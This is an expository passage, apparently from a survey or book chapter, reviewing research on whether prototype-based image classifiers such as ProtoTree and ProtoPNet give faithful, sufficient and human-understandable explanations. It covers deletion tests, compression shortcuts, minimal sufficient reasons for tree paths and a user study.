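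However, a cell can depend on much more than that square. The region of the photograph that can affect a cell is its receptive field. If a filter in the first layer covers 3 by 3 pixels, a second such filter, applied to the results of the first, depends on 5 by 5 pixels, and a third on 7 by 7. Some layers also shrink the grid, which makes the receptive field grow faster. In a deep network, it is often the whole image. *ProtoMask* points out that changes in parts of the image that look irrelevant can then affect a prototype.

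The position of the box depends only on which cell was closest, not on which pixels produced the numbers in that cell. Nauta and colleagues call the displayed tree faithful because each prototype is the embedding of a cell from a real training photograph. This guarantees that the reader sees the right photograph, but not that the pixels in the box produced the embedding.

### Deleting the pixels that should matter

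If the box marks what the network compared, blanking out those pixels should make the similarity fall. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, tried this on a ProtoTree trained on the bird photographs. They ranked the pixels by importance according to a display method, masked the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to 2%, and each time recalculated the similarity at the original cell. The result is a ratio:

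$$\tau(a) = \frac{\text{similarity after masking the top } a\% \text{ of pixels}}{\text{similarity in the original photograph}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the masked pixels hardly mattered.

They compared the default display with two methods that work backwards through the network from the similarity score. SmoothGrad estimates how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and averages the estimates over several noisy copies of the photograph. The other method, prototypical relevance propagation, comes from Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*. It treats the score as a quantity to share out, layer by layer, until all of it has reached the pixels. If neuron $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to the total input $z_j$ of neuron $j$, it receives

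$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$. A neuron with a relevance of 0.8 and two inputs that contributed 3 and 1 would pass 0.6 to the first and 0.2 to the second. A special rule handles the layer that compares the embedding with the prototype.

The table gives the similarity that remained, as a percentage of the original, averaged over all deletions up to 2%. It also gives the share of pictures that seemed to show background, meaning those with less than 5% of the highlighted pixels on the bird.

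| Display method | Similarity left: prototypes | Similarity left: test patches | Seem to show background: prototypes | Seem to show background: test patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (upsampling) | 98.0% | 95.0% | 35.4% | 51.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 90.5% | 82.0% | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| Relevance propagation | 76.5% | 65.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Two per cent of the photograph is about 1,000 pixels, almost exactly the area of one grid cell. Deleting the pixels that the default display ranks highest therefore removes roughly the square a reader would look at, but the similarity barely changes. The results for cars were close to those for birds.

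Relevance propagation finds pixels that matter more, but deleting them still leaves most of the similarity. When Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted more of the image, they had to remove about 7% of the pixels before the similarity to ProtoTree's prototypes fell below a fifth of its original value. With ProtoPNet on the same type of network, 2% was enough. They suggest that ProtoTree's prototypes respond to larger areas because all the classes share them, which prevents the prototypes from focusing on very small details. If so, a small patch around a bird's eye may cover less than a third of the area the network used.

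The 7% figure is less certain than the others. A photograph with many blanked pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may respond to the blanking itself. Xu-Darme and colleagues stopped at 2% in their main test for this reason.

### The catbird's leaf again

Nauta and colleagues relied on the default display when they interpreted the leaf that separates catbirds from terns as a learned bias. In the later test, more than a third of the prototypes looked like background with that display, but only one did with relevance propagation.

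The picture of the leaf is therefore weak evidence of what the network responded to, which may have been the leaf, the bird beside it or both. In one of Xu-Darme and colleagues' examples, the default pictures suggest that a ProtoTree is comparing tree branches, although the bird also affects the comparison. They did not test the catbird node. The terns' usual surroundings make a bias plausible, but they don't rule out that the node responded to the birds' feathers. Painting out the leaf and measuring the distance again would test this directly. If the distance rose above the cut-off of 0.69, the node's decision depended on the leaf.

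The choice of visualization method affects the proposal to repair such nodes by hand. In a tree with about 200 prototypes, someone relying on the default pictures might replace around 70, while someone using relevance propagation would have grounds to replace one.

The default display can also hide a bias. Gautam and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on a collection in which pictures of horses carried a photographer's watermark. For one horse prototype, the default display highlighted a corner that contained both grass and the watermark, so a viewer couldn't tell which one the network had used. Relevance propagation put most of the weight on the watermark. On a new photograph, the default display spread across the whole picture, while relevance propagation again highlighted the watermark. Most of the horse prototypes had encoded some information about the watermark, so deleting one of them would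 not have removed the bias.

The figure of 0.5% shows that almost no prototype depends on background alone, not that ProtoTree ignores backgrounds. By the 5% criterion, a prototype counts as showing the bird if about 50 of its 1,000 most important pixels fall on the bird, even if the other 950 fall on leaves. Prototypes that respond to large areas will nearly always pass. The two methods also give very different figures for the same test patches, 14.5% with SmoothGrad and 0.5% with relevance propagation. Relevance propagation did better on the deletion test, but the gap is a reason not to treat either figure as exact.

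### How far a better display helps

Relevance propagation is a post-hoc explanation method, the kind that prototype models were supposed to make unnecessary. Rudin's objection to such methods applies only partly here. The tree's routing is still exactly as displayed, but relevance propagation only approximates which parts of the input affected each node's comparison, and it can be wrong.

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, tested the approximation on the flat models ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool (whose classes share prototypes, as ProtoTree's do). They added noise everywhere except in the region that relevance propagation had highlighted. If that region contained everything relevant, the similarity and location of the match should have stayed about the same. Relevance propagation worked best for PIP-Net, while ProtoPNet's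 prototypes also responded to parts of the image outside the highlighted region. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that the method's success depends on how well the embedding separates different features, so it may be least reliable for networks that mix features together, which are also the ones that most need explaining.

Schlinge and colleagues found that ProtoPool's highlighted regions overlapped the background more than those of the other two models. They measured how much of each region lay outside the bird, rather than whether the region touched the bird at all. They did not test a tree, but ProtoTree might also do worse on this measure than the 0.5% suggests.

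A more thorough remedy is to restrict the network's input. *ProtoMask* cuts the photograph into segments and processes each separately, so a prototype can't depend on anything outside its segment. It still needs a post-hoc method to show which pixels within the segment mattered, but mistakes in that step can mislead less because they stay within the segment.

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured how much accuracy existing models would lose under a restriction of this kind. They studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let all the patches exchange information. For each model, they took the regions that its explanations refer to and processed each one with all the other patches removed. On the bird photographs, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points for the two least affected models, by 40 to 48 points for transformer versions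 of ProtoPNet and for ProtoPFormer, and by 82 points for ProtoViT, leaving it almost at chance.

Part of this loss could come from giving the networks an unfamiliar kind of input, so Tomczyk and colleagues retrained the last layers on isolated regions. This recovered only some of the accuracy. They also replaced a part of the bird with its average colour and measured how much of the evidence attributed to that part remained. In existing models, 75% to 95% remained, so a wing might still count as strong evidence after it had been erased.

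None of these models was a tree, and information spreads differently through ProtoTree's convolutional network. The results apply more directly to trees built on transformers, such as ViT-NeT.

Tomczyk and colleagues' own model processes each part alone and adds separate, visible terms for pairs of parts. It kept only 3% of the evidence after masking. The importance it assigned to parts had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effect of removing them, compared with at most 0.34 for the other models. Its average accuracy over 11 image collections was higher than the models it replaced achieved, although its main version uses a larger network than some of them. So restricting the information used for each part need not make a classifier less accurate, and a similar restriction might work for a tree.

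### When the network and the eye disagree

Even if the display marks exactly the right pixels, the reader will still misunderstand the comparison if the network's measure of similarity differs from their own. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that a prototype explanation is understandable only if the network scores two patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a person. They found failures in both directions in ProtoPNets trained on the bird photographs.

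The "head on stomach" experiment started with a photograph in which the network had sensibly matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's head. The researchers then searched for small pixel changes that would make the prototype more similar to some other place, such as the stomach, and less similar to the head. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. In the published examples, the network still classified the altered photographs correctly, but its explanation now matched the head prototype to the stomach.

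To measure how often this was possible, they took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to move each of the five strongest prototypes. They counted a photograph as a success if at least one prototype became more similar to the new place than to the old one. This worked for 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93.0% with another.

The receptive field of the cell over the stomach may also include the head, so the noise may have amplified information from the head rather than making the stomach itself resemble one. Hoffmann and colleagues did not distinguish between these possibilities. In either case, the reader sees two pictures with nothing obvious in common.

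The attack needs somebody to design the noise, so it is weak evidence about ordinary photographs. Their other experiment is more worrying because the cause could easily occur by accident. They chose 100 of the 200 species at random and saved all the photographs of those species as heavily compressed JPEG files. People can barely see the difference, but the networks trained on this collection learned to use it.

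| Network | Accuracy with the same species compressed | Accuracy on the original photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The drop for the affected species must be much larger than the overall drop in the table, because half of the test photographs are identical in both columns. If accuracy was initially the same on both halves, it fell from around 80% to between 9% and 18% on the affected species.

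For a compressed photograph, the display paired a plausible part of the bird with a similar-looking prototype. When Hoffmann and colleagues switched to the uncompressed version, the similarity dropped sharply, and different prototypes often scored highest. The network's similarity scores had depended partly on compression, which a box around a wing or a head could not show.

They tested remedies for both problems. Training the network on deliberately disturbed images reduced the success rate of the head-on-stomach attack to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell by about 20 points. For the compression problem, they compressed training images of all species at random. This made the similarities more stable and kept accuracy on the original photographs within two points of that of an ordinary ProtoPNet. But this remedy only works for a flaw that the developer has thought of.

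Schlinge and colleagues later tested a milder mix of changes to brightness, colour, sharpness, noise and compression. Of the three models, PIP-Net had the most stable prototypes, which is unsurprising because its training rewards the network for assigning two altered versions of the same patch to the same prototype. A tree could use the same kind of training. Neither study included ProtoTree, but ProtoTree measures distance in the same kind of embedding, and a small shift in distance can send a borderline image down the other branch.

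### A wing matched with a beak

Real photographs make it hard to check automatically whether a match makes sense. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) therefore created *FunnyBirds*, an artificial collection of 50 bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. A computer draws every bird and records which pixels belong to which part.

They used the collection to test ProtoPNet without asking people to rate similarity. If the network matches a patch of a new image to a prototype that shows a beak, the patch should contain at least part of a beak. Out of 1,000 patches, only 510 touched the same part as their prototype. Of all the patches, 26.3% touched none of the five parts, and 18.5% covered four or five of them.

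Even 510 is a generous count, because a patch that covers nearly the whole bird will almost always touch the right part. If all 185 of the largest patches passed for this reason, only 325 of the other 815 passed.

The result doesn't show how much of the problem lies in the network and how much in the display. ProtoPNet's default patches can be in the wrong place, so when a wing appears to be matched with a beak, the network may have made a correct match that the display boxed badly. Repeating the check with relevance propagation would help separate the two problems, though the distinction matters little to someone who uses the default explanations.

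### Explaining why two patches match

Xu-Darme and colleagues describe a method by Nauta and others that could supply the missing information about whether colour or shape mattered. It alters one property of an image at a time, such as hue, contrast, saturation, shape or texture, and records how much the similarity to each prototype changes. Suppose a bird has a similarity of 0.82 to a prototype that seems to show a red chest. If shifting the hue lowers this to 0.40, while altering the shape or texture leaves it above 0.75, then the match depended mainly on colour. In ProtoTree, the hue shift would also change the node's result from present to absent, because a part counts as present only when its similarity is above 0.5.

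Because the method changes the whole image, a badly placed box can't affect the result, but without a good display the method also can't distinguish the colour of the chest from the colour of the leaves behind it. It tests only properties chosen in advance, and a test for hue and shape would not have found the JPEG compression. Xu-Darme and colleagues add that some matches remain unintelligible even with this help, and conclude that comparing distances between embeddings is not enough to make a model interpretable. In *SIDE*, Dubovik, Struski and colleagues (2025) mention another approach, which is to build a network that processes colour separately from the start.

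Dubovik and colleagues' own model, SIDE, displays several training patches for each prototype, as Nauta and colleagues had suggested for ProtoTree. One prototype for picket fences matches both thick pillars and mushroom stems. Together, these patches suggest that the network responds to isolated vertical shapes, whereas a reader who saw only the mushroom might think of plants or the forest floor. SIDE also scored higher than ProtoPNet on the FunnyBirds measures of whether an explanation covers the parts that matter and ranks them correctly, but those measures don't test whether a person could name the property that produced a match.

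More examples can also show that a prototype doesn't stand for any single property. Schlinge and colleagues found that they could often guess what a prototype stood for from one image, but the guess failed when they compared that image with others. Across the whole test set, a typical prototype in each of the three models matched several different parts of the bird. PIP-Net did slightly better than the other two, but was notably less consistent than in its original study, which had looked only at the ten training images closest to each prototype.

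The closest matches to a prototype make it look more consistent than it is, and they are rarely the cases in doubt. A ProtoTree node could instead show a few patches with similarities just above 0.5 and a few just below. If readers can't see what separates the two groups, they don't understand the node's test, even if the prototype looks clear.

### Trees with whole examples

Boundary trees and pivot trees compare embeddings of entire inputs, so the picture in a node is exactly what the network received. This avoids the problem of misplaced patches, which is why Xu-Darme and colleagues left models with whole-image prototypes out of their study.

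But a whole picture gives the reader even less idea of why two inputs count as similar than a patch does. A patch of a wing at least suggests that the wing mattered, whereas an image could match the pivot tree's ship because of the hull, the water, the horizon or the overall brightness.

The compression experiment is a serious warning for the pivot tree that classifies mouth ulcers. Suppose one clinic supplied most of the tumour photographs, and its camera compressed them more than the other clinics' cameras did. The network could learn to place compressed photographs close together, and the justification shown for a diagnosis would then be two ulcers that look reasonably alike. Nothing in the studies of that tree suggests that this happened. But Hoffmann and colleagues single out medical images as the case where such a fault would be hardest to notice, because people are much better at seeing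 that a bird's head doesn't match its stomach than at judging whether two lesions match.

Some of the repairs for patches would also work here. Developers could change an input's colour or sharpness to see whether it takes a different path, or mask regions to see which ones affect the distance. For a proximity split, the difference between the distances to the two pivots is the useful measure, since it decides the branch.

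Pivot trees that compare tables or time series directly need none of these repairs, because they use no embedding.

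## Whether the path is a sufficient and concise reason

The path could be a poor reason for the prediction even if a reader understands every node on it and the pictures show exactly what the network compared. It might leave out something that affected the result, or include tests that made no difference.

A set of facts about an input is a sufficient reason for a prediction if every input that shares those facts gets the same prediction, whatever else varies. With $\kappa$ as the classifier, the facts in a set $E$ are sufficient for class $c$ if

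$$\text{for every input } x: \quad \text{all facts in } E \text{ hold for } x \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(x) = c$$

A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any one of its facts makes it insufficient. A prediction can have several minimal reasons of different sizes, so a minimal reason is not necessarily the smallest.

In an ordinary decision tree, every path is a sufficient reason, since any input that gives the same answers to the tests reaches the same leaf. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) found in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that many paths are not minimal.

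### A small tree in full

One of their examples is a published tree that predicts reoffending from the COMPAS data. It has only four tests and five leaves. Rudin helped develop the method that produced it, which finds optimal small trees. In the tree, "priors" means prior offences.

| Tests on the path | Prediction | Minimal reason |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 priors | Yes | The same |
| At most 3 priors; over 25 | No | The same |
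| At most 3 priors; 25 or under; juvenile crimes | Yes | 25 or under; juvenile crimes |
| At most 3 priors; 25 or under; no juvenile crimes; at least 2 priors | Yes | 2 or 3 priors; 25 or under |
| At most 3 priors; 25 or under; no juvenile crimes; fewer than 2 priors | No | Fewer than 2 priors; no juvenile crimes |

A 20-year-old with two priors and no juvenile crimes follows the fourth path. A reader would see "no juvenile crimes" among the reasons for predicting that this person will reoffend, which is absurd. If the same person had juvenile crimes, they would have reached a leaf one step earlier, and that leaf also predicts reoffending.

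To find a minimal reason, the algorithm checks the leaves that give a different prediction. A reason is sufficient if it contradicts every path to those leaves. This tree has two such paths. "25 or under" contradicts the path for people over 25, and "at least 2 priors" contradicts the path for people with fewer than 2, so the minimal reason consists of both facts. In a larger tree, the algorithm tries dropping the facts one at a time, and restores a fact if dropping it allows a different prediction.

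A path can also omit a good reason. If the same 20-year-old did have juvenile crimes, the third path would give age and juvenile crimes as the reason. But being 20 with two priors would have been enough without the juvenile crimes, and the third path has no test for at least two priors.

### Why some paths must be long

Even a well-built tree can contain redundant tests. Izza and colleagues prove this with a function that is true if at least one of $m$ yes-or-no features is true. For example, a machine might have ten warning lights and need repair if any of them is on. Whichever light the tree tests first, "on" leads to a leaf that predicts repair, and "off" leaves the same problem with nine lights. This repeats until one light remains, so some path has nine lights off and the tenth on, even though the tenth light alone is enough to predict repair.

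That path has ten tests, yet "the tenth light is on" is a sufficient reason by itself. Every tree that computes the function correctly, even the smallest, has such a path, whatever the order of its tests. With $m$ lights, the path is $m$ times as long as the minimal reason, so the ratio has no upper limit. A tree that tests for image parts would have the same problem if any one of several parts were enough to identify a class.

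Izza and colleagues looked at 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications. Every one had at least one redundant path, although all but one had fewer than ten leaves. Optimal trees also had redundant paths. In one that classifies tic-tac-toe positions, six of the eight paths were redundant, and one path with five tests had a minimal reason with two.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) ran a broader test in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, training trees on 80 data sets with two programs. The first was a commercial program designed to produce interpretable trees, which they limited to six levels. The second had no such limit. On average, 32.1% of paths were redundant with the first program and 46.9% with the second. These redundant paths covered 20.1% and 37.7% of all possible inputs, respectively. The coverage figures weight every combination of feature values equally,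 however unrealistic, so they don't show how many real cases would get a redundant explanation.

In the six-level trees, a redundant path typically contained one to three unnecessary features. This redundancy is minor, and a path in a four-level pivot tree would probably have only one or two unnecessary tests. Deep trees have much more redundancy. One path in a tree for thyroid data had 40 tests, but its minimal reasons had only five or six features. Part of the difference arises because a path can test the same feature several times. For example, a tree for census data had paths with 16 tests on only 12 features.

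A redundant path is still correct, and the algorithm can shorten it. Removing the redundancy took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for the first program and 0.29 for the second. Izza and colleagues conclude that trees need explaining but are easy to explain. This is milder than their statement that decision trees "ought not be deemed interpretable", which assumes that interpretability means having short explanations.

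The shortened reason is harder to check than the full path. A reader can check the path by following it, but has to look at the rest of the tree to check that "no juvenile crimes" is irrelevant. The shortened reason is therefore a post-hoc explanation, though an exact one. A path can also have many minimal reasons, so somebody has to choose which one to show. One path with ten tests had 39, each with two to four features, and finding the smallest one is computationally hard in general.

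### When one distance implies another

The trees in these studies test one feature at a time, and the algorithm assumes that features can vary independently. Distances to stored examples depend on one another, which creates a further kind of redundancy.

Let two pivots $p_1$ and $p_2$ be 10 apart, and suppose a path says "not within 5 of $p_2$" and then "within 3 of $p_1$". By the triangle inequality, going from $p_2$ to $p_1$ through the input $x$ can't be shorter than going directly. It follows that

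$$d(x,p_2) \;\ge\; d(p_1,p_2) - d(x,p_1) \;\ge\; 10 - 3 = 7$$

Any input within 3 of $p_1$ is therefore at least 7 from $p_2$, so the second fact on the path implies the first. In general, if two pivots are more than $r_1 + r_2$ apart, no input can be within $r_1$ of one and within $r_2$ of the other. If these two pivots were only 7 apart, an input could be 3 from $p_1$ and 4 from $p_2$, and the path would need both tests.

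Testing $p_2$ first is useful because it separates other inputs, and the test is redundant only for inputs later found to be close to $p_1$. An algorithm that treated the two tests as independent could miss this redundancy, because it might keep the first test to exclude an input close to both pivots, although no such input exists. One version of the algorithm that Izza and colleagues describe accepts rules about which inputs are impossible, and the triangle inequality could supply these rules.

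Such inferences mostly start from a close match. If an input is *not* within 3 of $p_1$, it could be almost anywhere, so a path of failed matches is harder to shorten.

ProtoTree needs more care because it uses the closest of 49 grid cells for each prototype. Two prototypes can therefore match different cells even if they are far apart. This is appropriate, since a bird can have both a red chest and a black wing. But one match can still imply another. If two prototypes are 0.2 apart and some cell is within 0.4 of the first, that cell is within 0.6 of the second. This is below the cut-off of 0.69, so both parts count as present and the second test is redundant.

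### How many prototypes fix a prediction

In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) applied the same geometry to ProtoPNet, which has no tree and adds up its evidence. They asked whether ProtoPNet's usual explanation, a fixed number of the best-matching prototypes (such as ten), is a sufficient reason for the prediction.

In their made-up example, a network with five prototypes has to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins.

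| Prototype | Strength of match | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

Multiplying the matches by the weights and adding them up gives 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin. An explanation with one prototype would show the royal's beak, with a match of 8. Suppose another photograph has the same matches, except that the emperor's beak has a match of 6 and the neck patch has a match of 7. Its scores are 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts an emperor penguin, but the explanation would still show the royal's beak, with a match of 8.

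An abductive latent explanation is a sufficient reason made of facts about the embedding. "Abductive" means reasoning from a result to what would explain it. The simplest method adds prototypes in order of their match, starting with the strongest, and calculates the worst case for the predicted class after each addition. When the explanation includes only the royal's beak, the other four matches could be anywhere from 0 to 8, so the prediction could still change. The next prototype is the neck patch, with a match of 3, so the remaining three can't exceed 3. The worst case is then 3 for the emperor's beak, 3 for the back and belly, and 0 for the crests. This gives 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so the two prototypes guarantee the prediction.

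The second prototype is evidence for the wrong species. It belongs in the explanation only because it limits how strong the matches below it can be. Someone who saw an emperor penguin's neck patch among the reasons for "royal penguin" would probably be confused.

A second method uses the distances between individual grid cells and prototypes:

1. Add the distance between one cell and one prototype to the explanation, starting with the closest pair.
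2. Use the triangle inequality to find the smallest and largest possible distances from that cell to every other prototype.
3. Turn these limits into limits on the matches, and then on the class scores.
4. Repeat until the predicted class beats every other class even in its worst case.
5. Go back through the explanation and remove each distance that the guarantee doesn't need.

A variant uses spheres instead of the triangle inequality. If a cell's distances from two prototypes are known, the cell lies where two spheres centred on them meet, and a smaller sphere around that region can give tighter limits.

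Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table shows how many prototypes the first method needed on average.

| Images | Accuracy | Prototypes at the start | Needed for right predictions | Needed for wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98% | 100 | 8.8 | – |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 83% | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
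| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 62% | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 |
| Flowers | 72% | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Cats and dogs | 82% | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Cars | 90% | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Birds | 84% | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

Only the digits needed fewer than ten prototypes on average. Soria and colleagues go somewhat too far in concluding that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations are misleading for these networks. For cars, correct predictions needed 12.3 on average, so many individual predictions may have needed fewer than ten. The method also guards against every combination of matches within its limits, including combinations that no photograph could produce, so some predictions may be safer than the averages imply. But for birds the average was over 200, so ten prototypes clearly fall far short of a guarantee.

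The distance method needed an average of 671 distances for correct predictions on birds, but for wrong ones it had to list all 98,000 pairs of cells and prototypes. On CIFAR-10, 6.6 distances were enough for a correct prediction, while the first method needed 36.9 prototypes. The CIFAR-10 network has only one grid cell, so each distance describes the whole image, as in a boundary tree or a pivot tree.

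In every collection where the researchers had wrong predictions to examine, those predictions needed longer explanations than correct ones. The researchers suggest that explanation length could be used to warn users about doubtful predictions. This is plausible because when two classes have similar scores, only very tight limits on the scores can show which is higher. But the gap between the two highest scores might serve the same purpose with almost no computation, and the study doesn't compare the two methods. The averages also don't show how often a warning based on length would be right.

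In *Beyond L2*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) extended the method to networks that measure similarity differently. TesNet, for example, uses cosine similarity. Cosine distance violates the triangle inequality, so they used the angle between two embeddings, which satisfies it. The pivot trees that did better on images with cosine distance would need the same change. The next table shows the average number of prototypes that the first method needed on the bird photographs.

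| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes needed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 81.4% | 95 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 |

More accurate networks didn't need longer explanations. PIP-Net's advantage comes from its design. Each cell's similarities to all the prototypes sum to 1, so a match of 0.9 leaves at most 0.1 for the others. Most of its weights are also zero, and none are negative. Even so, its shortest explanations averaged 30 prototypes on cats and dogs and 103 on flowers. Explanation length also varied widely. For PIP-Net on birds, the standard deviation was 38, about twice the average. The tables in this study don't separate right predictions from wrong ones, so they can't confirm the link between long explanations and errors.

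### What follows for trees

Neither study tested a tree, but the definitions imply that a tree should do better. In a flat network, every prototype that an explanation leaves out could still add to some other class's score. In a ProtoTree with hard routing, nodes off the path have no effect on the prediction. The three to nine tests on a path are therefore sufficient, whereas ProtoPNet needed over 200 prototypes for a sufficient explanation of the same kind of photograph. This advantage of trees makes Nauta and colleagues' comparison between nine prototypes and 2,000 fairer.

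This guarantee does not hold with soft routing. In the made-up tree with three prototypes, lowering the probability of "red chest" to 0.55 made the tree predict a Tree Swallow only because "long bill" had a probability of 0.10. If "long bill" had a probability of 0.50, the Tree Swallow leaf would drop from 0.41 to 0.22, and the tree would predict a Scarlet Tanager. The tests for a red chest and a black wing give the same results in both cases, so they are not a sufficient reason for either prediction.

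A soft path is a sufficient reason for the prediction if the probability that the image reaches the leaf, multiplied by the leaf's probability for its main class, is above 0.5, because no other class can then win. On a path with nine tests, each branch taken would need a probability of about 0.93. When the product is lower, the method of Soria and colleagues could in principle put limits on the nodes off the path and work out the worst case.

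Boundary trees use hard routing, but a display can easily leave out part of the reason. In the example with three digits, a display of just the 4 and the 9 shows only that the image is closer to the 9 than to the 4. That is also true of some images that are even closer to the 7, which the tree would classify as 7s. A sufficient reason has to include the children that the search passed over, up to 50 at each node in the version with a cap.

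### Sufficient for the tree but not for the reader

Even a complete path with hard routing is a sufficient reason only when read as a statement about distances. Any photograph with a cell within 0.69 of the first prototype, no cell within 0.69 of the second, and so on, will reach the same leaf. But the reader sees a picture instead of these distances, and takes the picture to mean "has a red chest". For the path to be sufficient in those terms, every photograph that appears to show a red chest would have to pass the red-chest test.

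Hoffmann and colleagues' compression experiment shows how this can fail. A reader's description of the chest and the wings would fit both the original photograph and the compressed one, yet a tree could give them different predictions.

Abductive latent explanations have the same limit, because they guarantee the prediction for a given set of facts about the embedding. Soria and colleagues acknowledge that prototypes have no direct link to human concepts. Other formal methods find a set of pixels that fixes the prediction whatever the rest of the image contains. Readers can see these pixels, but scattered pixels explain very little, and finding them is too slow for most realistic networks.

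Tests on named features don't have this problem. "Petal length within 1 cm of this flower's" means the same to the reader as it does in the tree. For photographs, researchers could measure the gap between the reader's interpretation and the tree's test by asking people which of the parts on a path are present in each of several hundred photographs, then counting how often photographs with the same answers reach the same leaf.

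## What people can do with the explanations

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran something close to that test in *HIVE*. They had people answer a ProtoTree's questions about photographs of birds, and also tested three other kinds of explanation. In all, 950 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, in 19 studies of 50 participants each. On average, participants rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

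### Answering the last two questions

In pilot studies, people found a ProtoTree's full explanation overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues simplified it. Participants saw the tree's decisions up to the last two nodes, then judged whether each of the two remaining prototypes was present in the photograph. Two yes-or-no answers lead to one of four classes, so random answers would be right 25% of the time.

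With the other methods, participants saw four possible predictions, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. The researchers hid the species names so that nobody could rely on knowing birds. These methods were ProtoPNet, GradCAM and BagNet. The last two produce heatmaps, which colour the regions of a photograph that count in favour of a class. GradCAM produces them for an ordinary network after training, and BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions.

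The table covers photographs that the models had classified correctly. The last column gives an estimate of how often participants knew the answer, assuming they guessed at random whenever they didn't.

| Explanation | Correct choice out of four | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 71.2% | 62% |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% | 39% |
| BagNet | 45.6% | 27% |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% | 12% |

ProtoTree's 33.8% is better than chance, but not by much. Participants had to get both nodes right, so if they were equally good at both, they answered about 58% of the individual questions correctly (0.58 × 0.58 is about 0.34), compared with 50% for guessing. At that rate, someone following a path of eight tests would reach the right leaf about once in 80 attempts.

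The comparison with the other methods is less reliable because the tasks differed. People with heatmaps compared four finished explanations, while people with ProtoTree did part of the classification themselves. The ProtoTree group would have needed to answer 74% of the questions correctly to match ProtoPNet's score.

The GradCAM result is also less impressive than it looks. When the network's prediction was wrong, only 26.4% of participants' choices were correct, which is about chance. Kim and colleagues also asked participants which class the network had predicted. They got this right 69.2% of the time when the network was right and 53.6% of the time when it was wrong. So the heatmaps often revealed the network's prediction, which is the correct answer whenever the network is right. That could account for nearly all of the 71.2%. The researchers did not repeat the four-way task on wrong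 predictions for ProtoPNet or ProtoTree.

### Reading a tree and answering its tests

People could do badly with ProtoTree because they can't read a tree or because they can't answer its tests. To check the first possibility, Kim and colleagues taught participants about decision trees with a simple two-level example, then asked whether the example tree's predictions were correct. Participants answered 86.5% of these questions correctly. The part of the ProtoTree they had to complete also had two levels, but each of its tests depended on an image patch.

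Other results from the study also suggest that the problem lies in the nodes. Participants rated how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the photograph, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.06 with the tree's own similarity scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Following the tree's tests in order didn't help participants judge its predictions. In a version of the study where they looked for the first step they disagreed with, they judged 52.8% of the predictions correctly, compared with 53.6% in the version with similarity ratings. Neither figure was significantly better than guessing.

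The correlation of 0.06 may exaggerate the problem. If participants mostly rated matches like those on the path that Elhadri and colleagues reproduced, which all scored above 0.95, the tree's scores had little variation for the ratings to match. The estimate of 58% per question doesn't have this weakness, because it depends only on whether people's judgments that a part is present match the tree's output.

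The evidence of a gap in similarity is weaker for ProtoPNet. The two correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, where negative values meant agreement. Neither was statistically significant, but their p-values match a calculation on only ten data points, which is too few to rule out moderate agreement.

The score of 86.5% comes from a tree with two levels, so it doesn't show that people can follow a long path either. The pilot participants who saw a full ProtoTree explanation had trouble with it. Length may well be a second difficulty, in addition to the unclear nodes.

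It also isn't certain which version of ProtoTree the participants saw. Kim and colleagues describe a tree with 511 decision nodes, which is the size of Nauta and colleagues' nine-level tree before pruning reduces it to about 202. If the study used the unpruned tree, some of the questions may have come from nodes that no longer separate any species, and participants would have had no sensible way to answer them. Pruning shortens the average path only from nine tests to 8.3, so most of the questions would have stayed the same. However, the removed tests could be mainly near the leaves, where the participants made their decisions.

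The choice of the last two nodes could have made the task easier or harder. Nauta and colleagues found that prototypes near the leaves were often clearer than those near the root. But these nodes have to separate the most similar species, and the participants were laypeople. An experienced birdwatcher might notice a difference in the bill that the participants missed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a better evaluation would involve experts and a real application.

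### Accepting right and wrong predictions alike

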